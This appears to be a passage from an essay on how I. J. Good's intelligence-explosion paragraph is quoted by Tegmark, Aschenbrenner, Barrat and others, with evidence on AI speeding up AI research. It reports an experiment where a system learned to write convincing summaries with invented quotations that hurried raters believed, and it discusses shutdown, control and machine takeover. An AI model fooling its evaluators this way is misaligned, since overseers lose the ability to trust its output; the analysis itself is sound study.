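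Critch and Russell left out the words about interference, speed and data, and the survey's gloss omits them too, but they are probably the most relevant today. If people must be quite sure of the machine's purpose only when they cannot interfere, then besides perfecting the purpose, they can make themselves safer by staying able to interfere. For example, a company can make an agent wait for approval before it spends money, or limit it to actions that somebody can reverse. Russell proposes that developers build a shutdown mechanism and be required to use it when they detect certain conditions, such as a system copying itself. This partly addresses Wiener's problem of knowing when to turn a machine off, but it helps only with dangers that someone has thought to list.

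It may be impossible, by contrast, to be quite sure that a machine has the purpose we want. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned from their ratings. Its summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and some contained invented quotations that the raters believed were real. The researchers wanted accurate summaries, but the system learned to write ones that looked accurate to someone in a hurry. In this case, the two problems in Wiener's sentence were connected, because people too slow to check the machine's work gave it the wrong purpose during training.

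Russell has drawn a more radical conclusion. In a passage from his 2019 book that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, he calls "putting in values" the mistake to avoid, because getting them exactly right is so difficult. While Wiener wanted people to be sure of the purpose before they started the machine, Russell would have the machine learn what people prefer and remain uncertain about it even after it starts. If that worked, a system would have a reason to let people correct it, but it would still have to leave them enough time to do so.

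## Max Tegmark's 2023 essay in TIME and Good's definition

Most people who changed Wiener's sentence cut words from it. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published by TIME on 25 April, cut almost nothing from Good's paragraph but added five words, so that Good defines "an ultraintelligent machine [what we now call AGI]". The square brackets mark the addition as Tegmark's, but it is wrong, because Good's machine is far more capable than what Tegmark himself calls AGI.

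### An asteroid that stops in time

Tegmark compares AI to the asteroid in the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect it but hardly anyone pays attention. He cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Each of his headings is an excuse for doing nothing, such as "There is no asteroid" or "It won't hit us for a long time".

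Tegmark cites Good under the heading "The asteroid will stop before hitting us". He criticizes people who accept that AGI may be coming but discuss only its lesser risks, "as if tech development will somehow stagnate at the AGI level". He thinks they have forgotten Good's "simple counterargument" because it is so old.

Without the gloss, someone who expects progress to stop at AGI can agree with all of Good's paragraph, because they think nobody will ever build an ultraintelligent machine. The argument works against their view only if it starts from AGI.

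The essay links the quotation to Wikipedia's article on Good instead of to his chapter. That is normal in a magazine, but the chapter discusses machines of ordinary human ability separately, and readers would need that passage to check the gloss. Some of the essay's readers were new to the subject, and *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it one of the best pieces to send to people who had not encountered AI risk before.

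Tegmark quotes the rest of Good's paragraph later, under "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable", including the whole docility condition and both remarks about science fiction. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) quoted Good less carefully in *The Singularity*, putting a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make" and dropping the condition without marking the cut. Good himself omits the condition in the conclusions to his chapter, where he writes that the machine will probably be the last invention people need make "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'".

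Tegmark introduces Good's docility condition as a more succinct version of his own view that superintelligence could bring enormous benefits "if it's aligned", meaning that its goals fit with human flourishing. The two conditions overlap but differ, because Good requires the machine to tell people how to control it, while an aligned machine might help people without taking their orders.

### Good's inference, step by step

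Good's argument takes him two sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. (This is Good's definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human being can.
4. Human beings designed the first ultraintelligent machine. (Unstated.)
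5. So that machine can design one better than itself.
6. The machine will use this ability, and the same will be true of each of its successors. (Unstated.)
7. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence will be left far behind.

Chalmers supplies the fourth step, and he makes the sixth explicit by supposing that every machine "does what it is capable of".

The step from 4 to 5 is less secure than it looks. Good compares the machine with "any man", but a large team would presumably design it, and a machine could surpass each member of a team without surpassing the team as a whole. Good's requirement that the machine be "far" better makes the step more plausible, as would running many copies of the machine.

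Good raises a possible objection to the sixth step, citing a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers takes the objection more seriously. He thinks that if an explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people or machines choose not to cause one, or actively prevent it. Tegmark expects that somebody will set AGI to work on better AI if they can, and notes that people had already asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, to make self-improving AI. Those requests show that some people would try, but don't rule out that others could stop them.

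### Three definitions

The essay defines both AGI and superintelligence, so its readers can compare them with Good's machine.

| Machine | Compared with | Range of abilities | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | "any man however clever" | "all the intellectual activities" | "far surpass" |
| AGI in the essay | "human beings" | "most intellectual tasks", including AI development | None: it can "learn and perform" them |
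| Superintelligence in the essay | "human level" | "general intelligence" | "far beyond" |

Good's machine differs from the essay's AGI in every column and is very close to the essay's superintelligence. If "human level" means the level of an ordinary person, Good's standard is higher than the essay's. Wilks also traced the idea of artificial superintelligence, not AGI, to Good's machine.

The rest of the essay only makes sense if AGI and Good's machine are different. Tegmark says that superintelligence will probably follow AGI in less than a year, but if AGI already far surpassed everybody, it would already be superintelligence. He also cites a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Under the gloss, these would be sparks of a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. He quotes the docility condition to make a point about superintelligence.

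"What we now call AGI" was also an inaccurate description of how other people used the term. *AGI* (2023), a paper about education from the same month, says the term "usually refers to" machines with human-like cognitive abilities. Tegmark later helped write *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which gives a stricter definition. It sets the standard at "a well-educated adult" and explicitly rejects "a superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know and can do.

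Definitions of AGI vary. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects and criticizes several. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which is more demanding than Tegmark's "most". Another definition requires performance "matching or exceeding human levels". A machine like Good's would satisfy all of these definitions, but a much weaker machine would too.

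Tegmark's Future of Life Institute uses "superintelligence" to mean something close to Good's machine. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it for the institute as AI that outperforms "all humans at most cognitive tasks". That is weaker than Good's definition, which requires a machine to "far surpass" humans in "all" activities. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which, like Good's definition, requires a wide margin.

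### The premise that the gloss requires

Good's third step follows from his definition, because a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything intellectual also far surpasses them at designing machines. The AGI in Tegmark's essay can do most of what people can do, but that doesn't imply it can do those things better. To get from AGI to an intelligence explosion, Tegmark needs the further premise that a system at about human level can design better systems without people, and that its successors can do the same.

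Tegmark can defend this premise by pointing to the last three words of his definition, "including AI development". If people could improve on the first AGI by continuing to work on it, a system that does AI development as well as they do could make the same improvements without surpassing anybody. On this view, the explosion depends on skill at AI development and doesn't require a machine that is better than people at everything.

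Chalmers writes that the path to superintelligence "need not start at the human level", because a much less intelligent system could begin it if it were good enough at improving itself. He also shows that the argument doesn't require a general notion of intelligence. It requires only an ability, such as programming, that improves the capacity to build systems with more of that same ability, and some link between that ability and the others people care about. But he says it is "not obvious" that any system below human level could start the process, and he regards the strength of the link as an open question. Systems that keep getting better at programming, for example, might not get much better at science or war.

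The best historical support for the defence is Good's 1959 lecture, in which a machine that is merely "good enough" sets off the explosion. Muehlhauser treats the lecture as the first description of what Good later called an intelligence explosion. Good also guessed in it that no artificial brain would be very useful until it was near a "critical size", so people would go almost directly from having no very good machine to having many "exceedingly good ones". Tegmark could have made his point about AGI by quoting the lecture, without adding anything.

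Before Tegmark, other campaigners had also understated how smart Good thought a machine must be to start an intelligence explosion. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues attribute to Good's 1965 chapter the idea of machines "smart enough to make themselves smarter". This describes his 1959 lecture better than the chapter, where the machine that starts the explosion is already far smarter than anybody.

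The chapter does connect a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one, but there people would get from the first to the second by spending more money, and the first machine would not have to design the second. Good was replying to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion, and his "fairly probable" remark about doubling the cost was part of his reply.

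The gloss therefore makes Good seem more certain than he was. Tegmark keeps every qualifier in the text he quotes, but by calling the ultraintelligent machine AGI, he extends "unquestionably" to the step from human level to ultraintelligence, which Good had hedged.

Chalmers uses separate premises to get from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and from there to superintelligence. He bases only the second on Good. For the first, he argues that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, and will soon extend it. He notes that biological reproduction also creates human-level intelligence but isn't such a method, because doing it better wouldn't necessarily produce geniuses. Tegmark could have used this argument against people who expect progress to stop at AGI, and it would work even if AGI didn't help design its successor.

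"Including AI development" is also too vague to support the defence. It could mean doing one researcher's job under supervision, or doing everything an AI company does, and only the second leaves people out. Tegmark believes that progress towards AGI will involve "ever fewer humans in the loop, culminating in none". He is predicting where a trend will end, and a few tasks that only people could do would be enough to delay that outcome.

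Including AI development in the definition also makes AGI harder to achieve. A system that could do most human tasks but not AI research would not count as AGI in Tegmark's essay, though it might well count under other definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten kinds of ability, including reasoning, memory and mathematics, and deliberately leave out specialized professional know-how, so a system could score 100% without being tested on whether it can develop AI.

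### How fast and how far

Even with the extra premise, the argument includes no timetable. Tegmark says that once people are no longer involved, the time AI takes to double in power may shrink from years to "weeks or hours". Good's paragraph contains no such figures. Tegmark relies on a forecast from Metaculus for the interval between AGI and superintelligence, but the website only collects people's predictions, which can't establish how long the step will take.

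Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion" and points out that either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, a machine might take two years to design a successor that thinks twice as fast. The successor would do the same work in one year, the next machine in six months, and so on, so the total would never exceed four years, however many generations there were. This assumes that only thinking takes time. If each generation also had to wait six months for a factory to make its chips, only two generations would fit into four years.

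How far the process goes depends on whether an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In his example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains level off at about 21% above the starting point.

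The starting point matters most if the gains run into diminishing returns like these. Human intelligence would still be "left far behind" by Good's machine, which by definition is far ahead of everyone from the start. An AGI that started at human level would end up only about a fifth better than people, which would make it useful and perhaps dangerous, but not superintelligent. Tegmark's version of the argument therefore depends on the gains continuing, while this part of Good's conclusion does not.

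Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind but doubts that they would stop the process. He argues that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design, and gives the example of Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed "nothing of importance". One comparison between two people is weak evidence about a long series of machines. Yudkowsky, who worries about an intelligence explosion as much as Tegmark does, quotes Good's paragraph at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long study of how much each improvement would contribute to the next. In the heading of his final chapter, he calls the subject "An Open Problem".

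Tegmark has a good reply to people who doubt that language models could improve themselves quickly. He says that Good never assumed the machine would keep the same design, and that much better designs must be possible because Einstein's brain was better at physics than GPT-4 while learning from far less data and using only 12 watts. The example makes it very likely that better designs are possible, but it doesn't show how hard they are to find, and human researchers, who have had such brains all along, had not yet found them. Tegmark also says the laws of physics would allow a clump of matter to do about 10³³ times more computing than the best technology of 2023, but self-improvement could stop far short of that limit.

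## Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay and the intelligence explosion

Tegmark's gloss skipped the step from AGI to a machine like Good's. A year later, in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay of more than 160 pages. One chapter is about that step and gives numerical estimates for it. Aschenbrenner warns that nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than people, and that "failure could easily be catastrophic". But he doesn't want AI development to stop. He thinks "the free world's very survival" depends on staying ahead of China, and he expected the American government to have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

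### Where the quotation stops

Aschenbrenner opens his chapter on the intelligence explosion with Good's famous paragraph, quoted from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine onwards. He puts a full stop after "need ever make", where Good has a comma and adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

| Good's chapter, 1965 | Aschenbrenner's epigraph | Effect of the change |
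|---|---|---|
| "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" | Kept | None |
| "could design even better machines" | Kept | None |
| "unquestionably" | Kept | None |
| A pointer to three items in the bibliography | Absent, with no ellipsis | Hides that Good cited other work |
| "provided that the machine is docile enough" | Absent, with no ellipsis | Turns a conditional benefit into a plain promise |
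| Two remarks about science fiction | Absent | Little |

Chalmers had made the same cut without marking it. The cut doesn't affect the claim about the explosion, and it is less misleading here than it might be elsewhere. Directly after the epigraph, Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs, so hardly anyone would think he promises only good things. He also links the epigraph to a copy of Good's text, where readers can check it.

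Still, Aschenbrenner cut the docility condition, the part of Good's paragraph closest to his own worry. A later chapter of his essay is about "superalignment", the problem of controlling systems much smarter than their makers, which he calls unsolved but solvable.

### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that better algorithms had been making AI training about half an order of magnitude more efficient every year, so the same computing power went roughly three times as far. He extended this and other trends and found it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run many copies of that AI.

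Aschenbrenner estimates the number of researcher-equivalents in a footnote. He assumes tens of millions of AI chips, each costing about $1 an hour. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the short pieces of text a language model produces, so thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output equals the thinking of about 170 million people. He rounds this up to 200 million, sets half of the chips aside for experiments, and arrives at 100 million researcher-equivalents working day and night. He says the exact figures don't matter beyond "a simple plausibility demonstration".

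The calculation estimates how much text the machines would produce. Aschenbrenner separately assumes that their thinking would be as good as a leading researcher's, and this assumption matters more than the number of chips.

Aschenbrenner then estimates that a company could instead run a million copies at 100 times human speed. He says that running fewer, faster copies wastes some computing power, but his estimate doesn't account for this, since a million researchers at that speed do as much thinking as 100 million at human speed. He later forecasts 100 million researchers who each work at 100 times human speed, which would require the automated researchers to make the models 10 or 100 times faster first. As a precedent, he cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came a year after the original GPT-4 and ran about ten times as fast.

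At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of algorithmic progress multiply efficiency by 100,000. Aschenbrenner thinks the automated researchers could achieve this in one year. They would put in about a million times the effort of a company's few hundred human researchers, so he considers a tenfold acceleration conservative. He compares the gain to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He argues that a second jump of that size, starting from AGI, would lead to superintelligence "perhaps in 1 year". Because the arithmetic covers only efficiency, his estimate of how much more intelligent the machines would be depends on the comparison with schoolchildren, and nobody knows whether that comparison holds above human level.

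### Why not overnight

Aschenbrenner takes the objections seriously. He thinks the most important is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million times as many researchers would have no more chips. He replies that they could use the same chips at least ten times as effectively. They could run small tests and extrapolate, and check every line of code before starting. People at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would by itself cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of three to ten. The machines might also learn to predict results well enough to skip many experiments.

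He also repeats what he considers the best version of the objection, from his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury thinks the tens of thousands of academics working on machine learning contribute little to the most advanced models because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answers that few of them are as good as the companies' researchers, that most didn't work on language models until recently, and that they don't know the companies' unpublished methods. These are fair explanations of why academics contribute little, but they don't establish the factor of ten. For that, he relies mainly on finding it "hard to imagine" that such capable researchers could do worse.

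| Other bottleneck | Aschenbrenner's reply |
|---|---|
| People remain necessary for part of the job | This probably delays the explosion by only a couple of years |
| Algorithms may be close to their limits | Present methods are rudimentary, so another decade's worth of gains is probably possible |
| Ideas get harder to find | A millionfold increase in effort is far more than past progress needed |
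| Returns diminish and the explosion fizzles out | The initial boost probably outweighs this for several orders of magnitude |

The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people need as long as before for the rest, the project goes at most ten times as fast, however many machines are available. Aschenbrenner himself says that the last 10% of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate. In that case, his tenfold acceleration would be the maximum, and a company would reach it only if the other 90% took no time.

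Aschenbrenner concludes that an overnight intelligence explosion is implausible. He expects the transition from fully automated researchers to vastly superhuman AI to take about a year, possibly only a few months, and at most a few years.

### What Good adds to the argument

Good argues that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design a better machine. Aschenbrenner's argument starts from machines about as capable as the best human researchers, and he expects an intelligence explosion because there would be many of them and they would think fast. He quotes Good in the chapter's epigraph, but none of his numbers depend on Good, and the chapter would be no weaker without the quotation.

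Good's "unquestionably" also applies to a later stage than the one Aschenbrenner is forecasting. Good was describing what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Such a machine is already a superintelligence in the essay's terms, and Aschenbrenner is forecasting when AI will reach that level. Someone who reads the epigraph first could easily transfer Good's certainty to the forecast, but Aschenbrenner doesn't. He writes "probably", "perhaps" and "plausible" throughout, and it is unusual for a modern writer to hedge more than the authority he quotes.

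The quotation gives the source of the term "intelligence explosion" and shows that Good, a serious mathematician, described the idea decades before any company could use it to raise money. That is a reasonable answer to people who dismiss the idea as marketing, but it has no bearing on whether the step from AGI to superintelligence would take one year or thirty.

### Racing and restraint

The first sentence of Good's chapter, which makes human survival depend on building the machine early, would have suited Aschenbrenner's policy better than the paragraph he chose. Even so, it is an imperfect fit. Good wrote about the survival of "man" and named no rival. Building the machine early is also a different aim from building it before somebody else does, since a country with a comfortable lead could slow down and still come first. (Good later changed his mind about the sentence.)

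People who favour restraint can cite Good's 1959 lecture, in which he expected machines to take over "all the problems of science and technology" and wanted them to aim to serve human beings. If nobody knows how to give machines that aim reliably, as Aschenbrenner more or less admits, the lecture offers a good reason to wait until somebody does.

Supporters of a race answer that if others will build the machine regardless, the first builders should be people who care about its aim, and that a lead would give them time to be careful. In the 1959 passage, Good doesn't discuss who should build the machines or how soon. But he did write "human beings" without singling out any group of them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and a machine that secured such an advantage for one government would serve some human beings against others.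 Both sides can therefore quote Good accurately, but they disagree about whether rivals would hold back too, which he doesn't address.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

In 1965 Good had no AI systems that could help design other AI systems. Such systems existed by 2026, and the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tried to measure how much difference they made at Anthropic. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

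METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate comes mainly from an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

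METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. Acceleration alone is not evidence of AI's help, because a new technique can speed up progress even if people do all the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on three of four measures had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

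At twice the old pace, one year brings about two years of progress, whereas Aschenbrenner predicted ten. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because he counts gains in efficiency and METR counts points on benchmarks. His prediction also assumes fully automated research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The work that humans still do probably explains part of the gap between that rise and the doubled pace of progress.

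METR's result is relevant to an unstated premise of Good's inference, that a person or machine will actually use AI's abilities to build better AI. Anthropic plainly does, and it seems to be working. METR measured what people and AI achieved together, so the result doesn't show that a machine can design its successor.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Measurement is also becoming harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found when they tested publicly available models for METR (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

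Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that on 12 September, while METR was still at work in his company, Amodei publicly urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Chalmers thought this kind of choice was the most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. Most of METR's data came from before the appeal, so they cannot show whether it had any effect. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the year ahead. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early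 warning threshold.

### Choosing experiments

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on automated researchers getting at least ten times as much out of the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something very close to this in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI system wrote the code and stayed the same in every run. Each run had 40 hours on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

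The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the faster pace continued, a model would reach Aschenbrenner's factor of ten a little over six months after Opus 5.5.

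There are good reasons not to count on it. The quality of the models' final results had doubled only every 14.6 months, regardless of how much computing time they used, and showed no acceleration. The problems also had a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

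Some evidence supports Aschenbrenner's hope that machines will skip experiments by predicting their results, but on a slower schedule than his. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They found that models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

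These results bear on Good's claim that the machine can design better machines than any human being can. Opus 5.5 did better than good researchers at one part of that work, when somebody else had chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can pick problems worth solving, which may be the harder part. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. Most of the efficient runs combined published methods. The human experts invented nothing new either, so this doesn't show that the models are less original, but Jaffe and Sherburn think progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

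## Books for general readers, 2013–2025

James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, wrote *Our Final Invention* (2013) to tell general readers about the danger of machines cleverer than people. In an extract from the book, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he complains that people who quote Good's paragraph "almost always" leave out both the docility condition and the chapter's first sentence, where Good writes that human survival depends on building the machine early. Aschenbrenner cut the docility condition from the paragraph eleven years after Barrat's book.

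Barrat first quotes Good's paragraph without the condition, ending the quotation with an ellipsis after "need ever make". He explains the intelligence explosion, then quotes the last sentence in full and emphasizes the condition.

Barrat takes the first sentence of Good's chapter to mean that Good thought only better thinking could save people from problems such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race. This is a reasonable guess, but part of Barrat's support for it is President Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, which he lists among the troubles of the years before Good wrote. Good had finished his first draft seven months earlier. Barrat also suggests that Good hoped for another machine like Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer. In a 1996 interview that Barrat cites, Good said less dramatically that he wrote the chapter because he had been studying artificial neural networks.

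Half of Barrat's complaint is out of date. Bostrom kept the docility condition in *Superintelligence* the following year, in the passage on Bookmate. Tegmark, PauseAI and two entrants in the 2022 competition also kept it. But none of them quoted Good's first sentence along with the paragraph, and that sentence is more awkward than the docility condition for anyone who cites Good in favour of delay.

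### "Survival" and "extinction"

Barrat also reported that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, to talk to Good's friends, including Leslie Pendleton, who had been Good's assistant since 1980. She recalled the change and, before Barrat left, gave him a copy of a short autobiography.

Good wrote the biography in 1998, when the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for one to go with his acceptance speech. According to Barrat, Good submitted the text, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Writing in the third person, Good recalls his sentence about survival, which he dates to the Cold War, and says he "now suspects" that "survival" should be "extinction". He compares people to lemmings and thinks that, because of competition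 between countries, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over".

The wording, the date and Pendleton's recollection all come from Barrat. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* confirms the award and the year, but its biography of Good does not mention extinction. A longer biography from the society and Good's own curriculum vitae (2004) do not mention it either. None of these omissions is strong evidence against Barrat's account, for the reasons in the table.

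| Document | Date | What it has about the machine | Why it doesn't contradict Barrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer biography, IEEE Computer Society | 1995, updated 2012 | Nothing about extinction | The original is older than the 1998 text, and the update adds only Good's death and a new portrait |
| Award page, IEEE Computer Society | Undated | Nothing about extinction | Apart from the award itself, the honours it lists stop in 1990, so the biography is probably older than the 1998 text too |
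| Curriculum vitae, Good | July 2004 | Nothing | It lists jobs, prizes and publications, and hardly any opinions |
| Reissue of the chapter's opening, Good | March 2005 | "The survival of man", unchanged | It is a reprint, and reprints normally keep the original wording |

The 1998 text that Barrat quotes is probably genuine. Barrat calls it playful, and Good was playful in the same way in his curriculum vitae, where he says he "cannot legally prove" that he rediscovered irrational numbers at the age of nine, "but he can defend" the claim. The last remark Barrat quotes from the text, that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image", comes from the opening of Good's 1965 chapter, so whoever wrote the text knew the chapter.

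Barrat makes small mistakes about Good elsewhere in the extract. He gives Good's birth year as 1915 instead of 1916, and places him in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park instead of Hut 8. These are background details, but a second copy of the text would be useful. If Good submitted it, the society must have received a copy. Another might be among his papers at Virginia Tech, which include correspondence and 36 bound volumes of articles and reviews. Until a second copy is found, it is safest to say that, according to Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected this.

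People who repeat Good's remark can easily leave out "now suspects", which turns a doubt he had in old age into a correction. A course page at Roanoke College has only the words "'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'", and credits them to Barrat instead of Good.

It is also unclear how literally Good meant the substitution. He probably meant that the machine would destroy humanity instead of saving it, because he goes on to say that people cannot prevent the takeover. Read strictly, "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" would mean that people could avoid extinction by not building the machine early, which would suit campaigners for a pause.

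Of all the three men's remarks, this one comes closest to the view that Russell attributed to Turing, that the problem is "insoluble". Good's reason is political, though. He says that rival countries would not stop building such a machine, not that nobody could work out how to control it. Quoting him in support of an international ban is therefore at odds with his view that countries would not hold back.

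Barrat calls the 1998 text a "U-turn", which makes the change sound more sudden than it was. Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race as a possible outcome in his 1959 lecture. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he emphasized the "promise and dangers" of an ultraintelligent machine, which he expected within a few decades, and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerized cooperation between countries. By 1998 he expected competition between countries to decide the outcome, so he may have lost confidence in governments more than in machines.

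The 1970 article is a better source than the 1998 text for showing that Good took the danger seriously, because he published it and anyone can check it. A drawback is that Good thought the machine might arrive in about 1993 or 1994, and those dates had passed before he wrote his autobiography. Hardly anyone noticed the warning or the forecast, and the article's discussion of superintelligence seems to have gone uncited until 2012.

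### Good's term without his words

Good's name reached general readers as early as 1968, in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Clarke explains the computer HAL's ability to think by crediting Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky with showing in the 1980s how neural networks could be generated automatically. According to the IEEE Computer Society, Good later wished that Clarke had said the 1990s. Clarke did not include Good's argument about an "intelligence explosion". Some more recent writers have used that term, which is Good's, to make a different argument.

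Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, an excerpt from a book, says experts use "intelligence explosion" to mean a "hard takeoff", a swift and radical transition from AGI to superintelligence. A "soft takeoff" is slower and produces fairly stable machines that don't keep improving themselves. This definition starts Good's explosion at an earlier stage, as Tegmark's square brackets did, but Bess isn't quoting Good and so doesn't misquote him. Bess can define the term as he likes, as long as readers don't apply Good's "unquestionably" to his definition.

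Barrat used the term as the title of his next book, *The intelligence explosion* (Barrat, 2025). Its contents page lists three chapters with the same name, subtitled "lighting the fuse", "two roads to ignition" and "countdown". The subtitles take Good's metaphor further than he did. A countdown implies a known end, but Good's paragraph gives no date or way to calculate one.

In its review of Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion*, Kirkus Reviews describes the explosion as AIs rapidly improving themselves, "eventually outpacing human intelligence and slipping out of our control". This description starts the explosion before machines outpace people and adds loss of control, which is not part of Good's definition. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Barrat thinks that generative AI, which produces text and images, could eventually lead to a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent"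 than humans. Nobody has a scale on which intelligence can be multiplied by a million, so this figure only sounds more exact than Good's phrase "far surpass", which at least makes clear what to compare the machine with.

Judging by the reviews, little of Barrat's case depends on Good's authority. Kirkus Reviews mentions fierce competition between technology companies, and Publishers Weekly mentions companies that have "chained themselves" to systems they can't fully control. Readers can look for evidence of both without knowing that Good coined the phrase in the book's title.

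The loosest use of "intelligence explosion" is in London Review Bookshop's description of the 2023 reissue of Barrat's first book, *Our Final Invention*, which has a new preface. The bookshop credits the book with predicting much of the "intelligence explosion" that is "now ripping through our culture". Here the term can only mean the spread of AI products. No ultraintelligent machine existed in 2023, so nothing had happened that Good would have called an intelligence explosion. A reader who met the term there would think that Good's prediction had come true.

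*The Era of Global Risk* (2023), a collection of academic essays free to read online, includes *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on whether AI could threaten human existence. The chapter quotes Good's definition, the word "unquestionably" and the whole docility condition. It says the condition "hints" at possible risks, which is accurate because the condition implies a danger without describing one.

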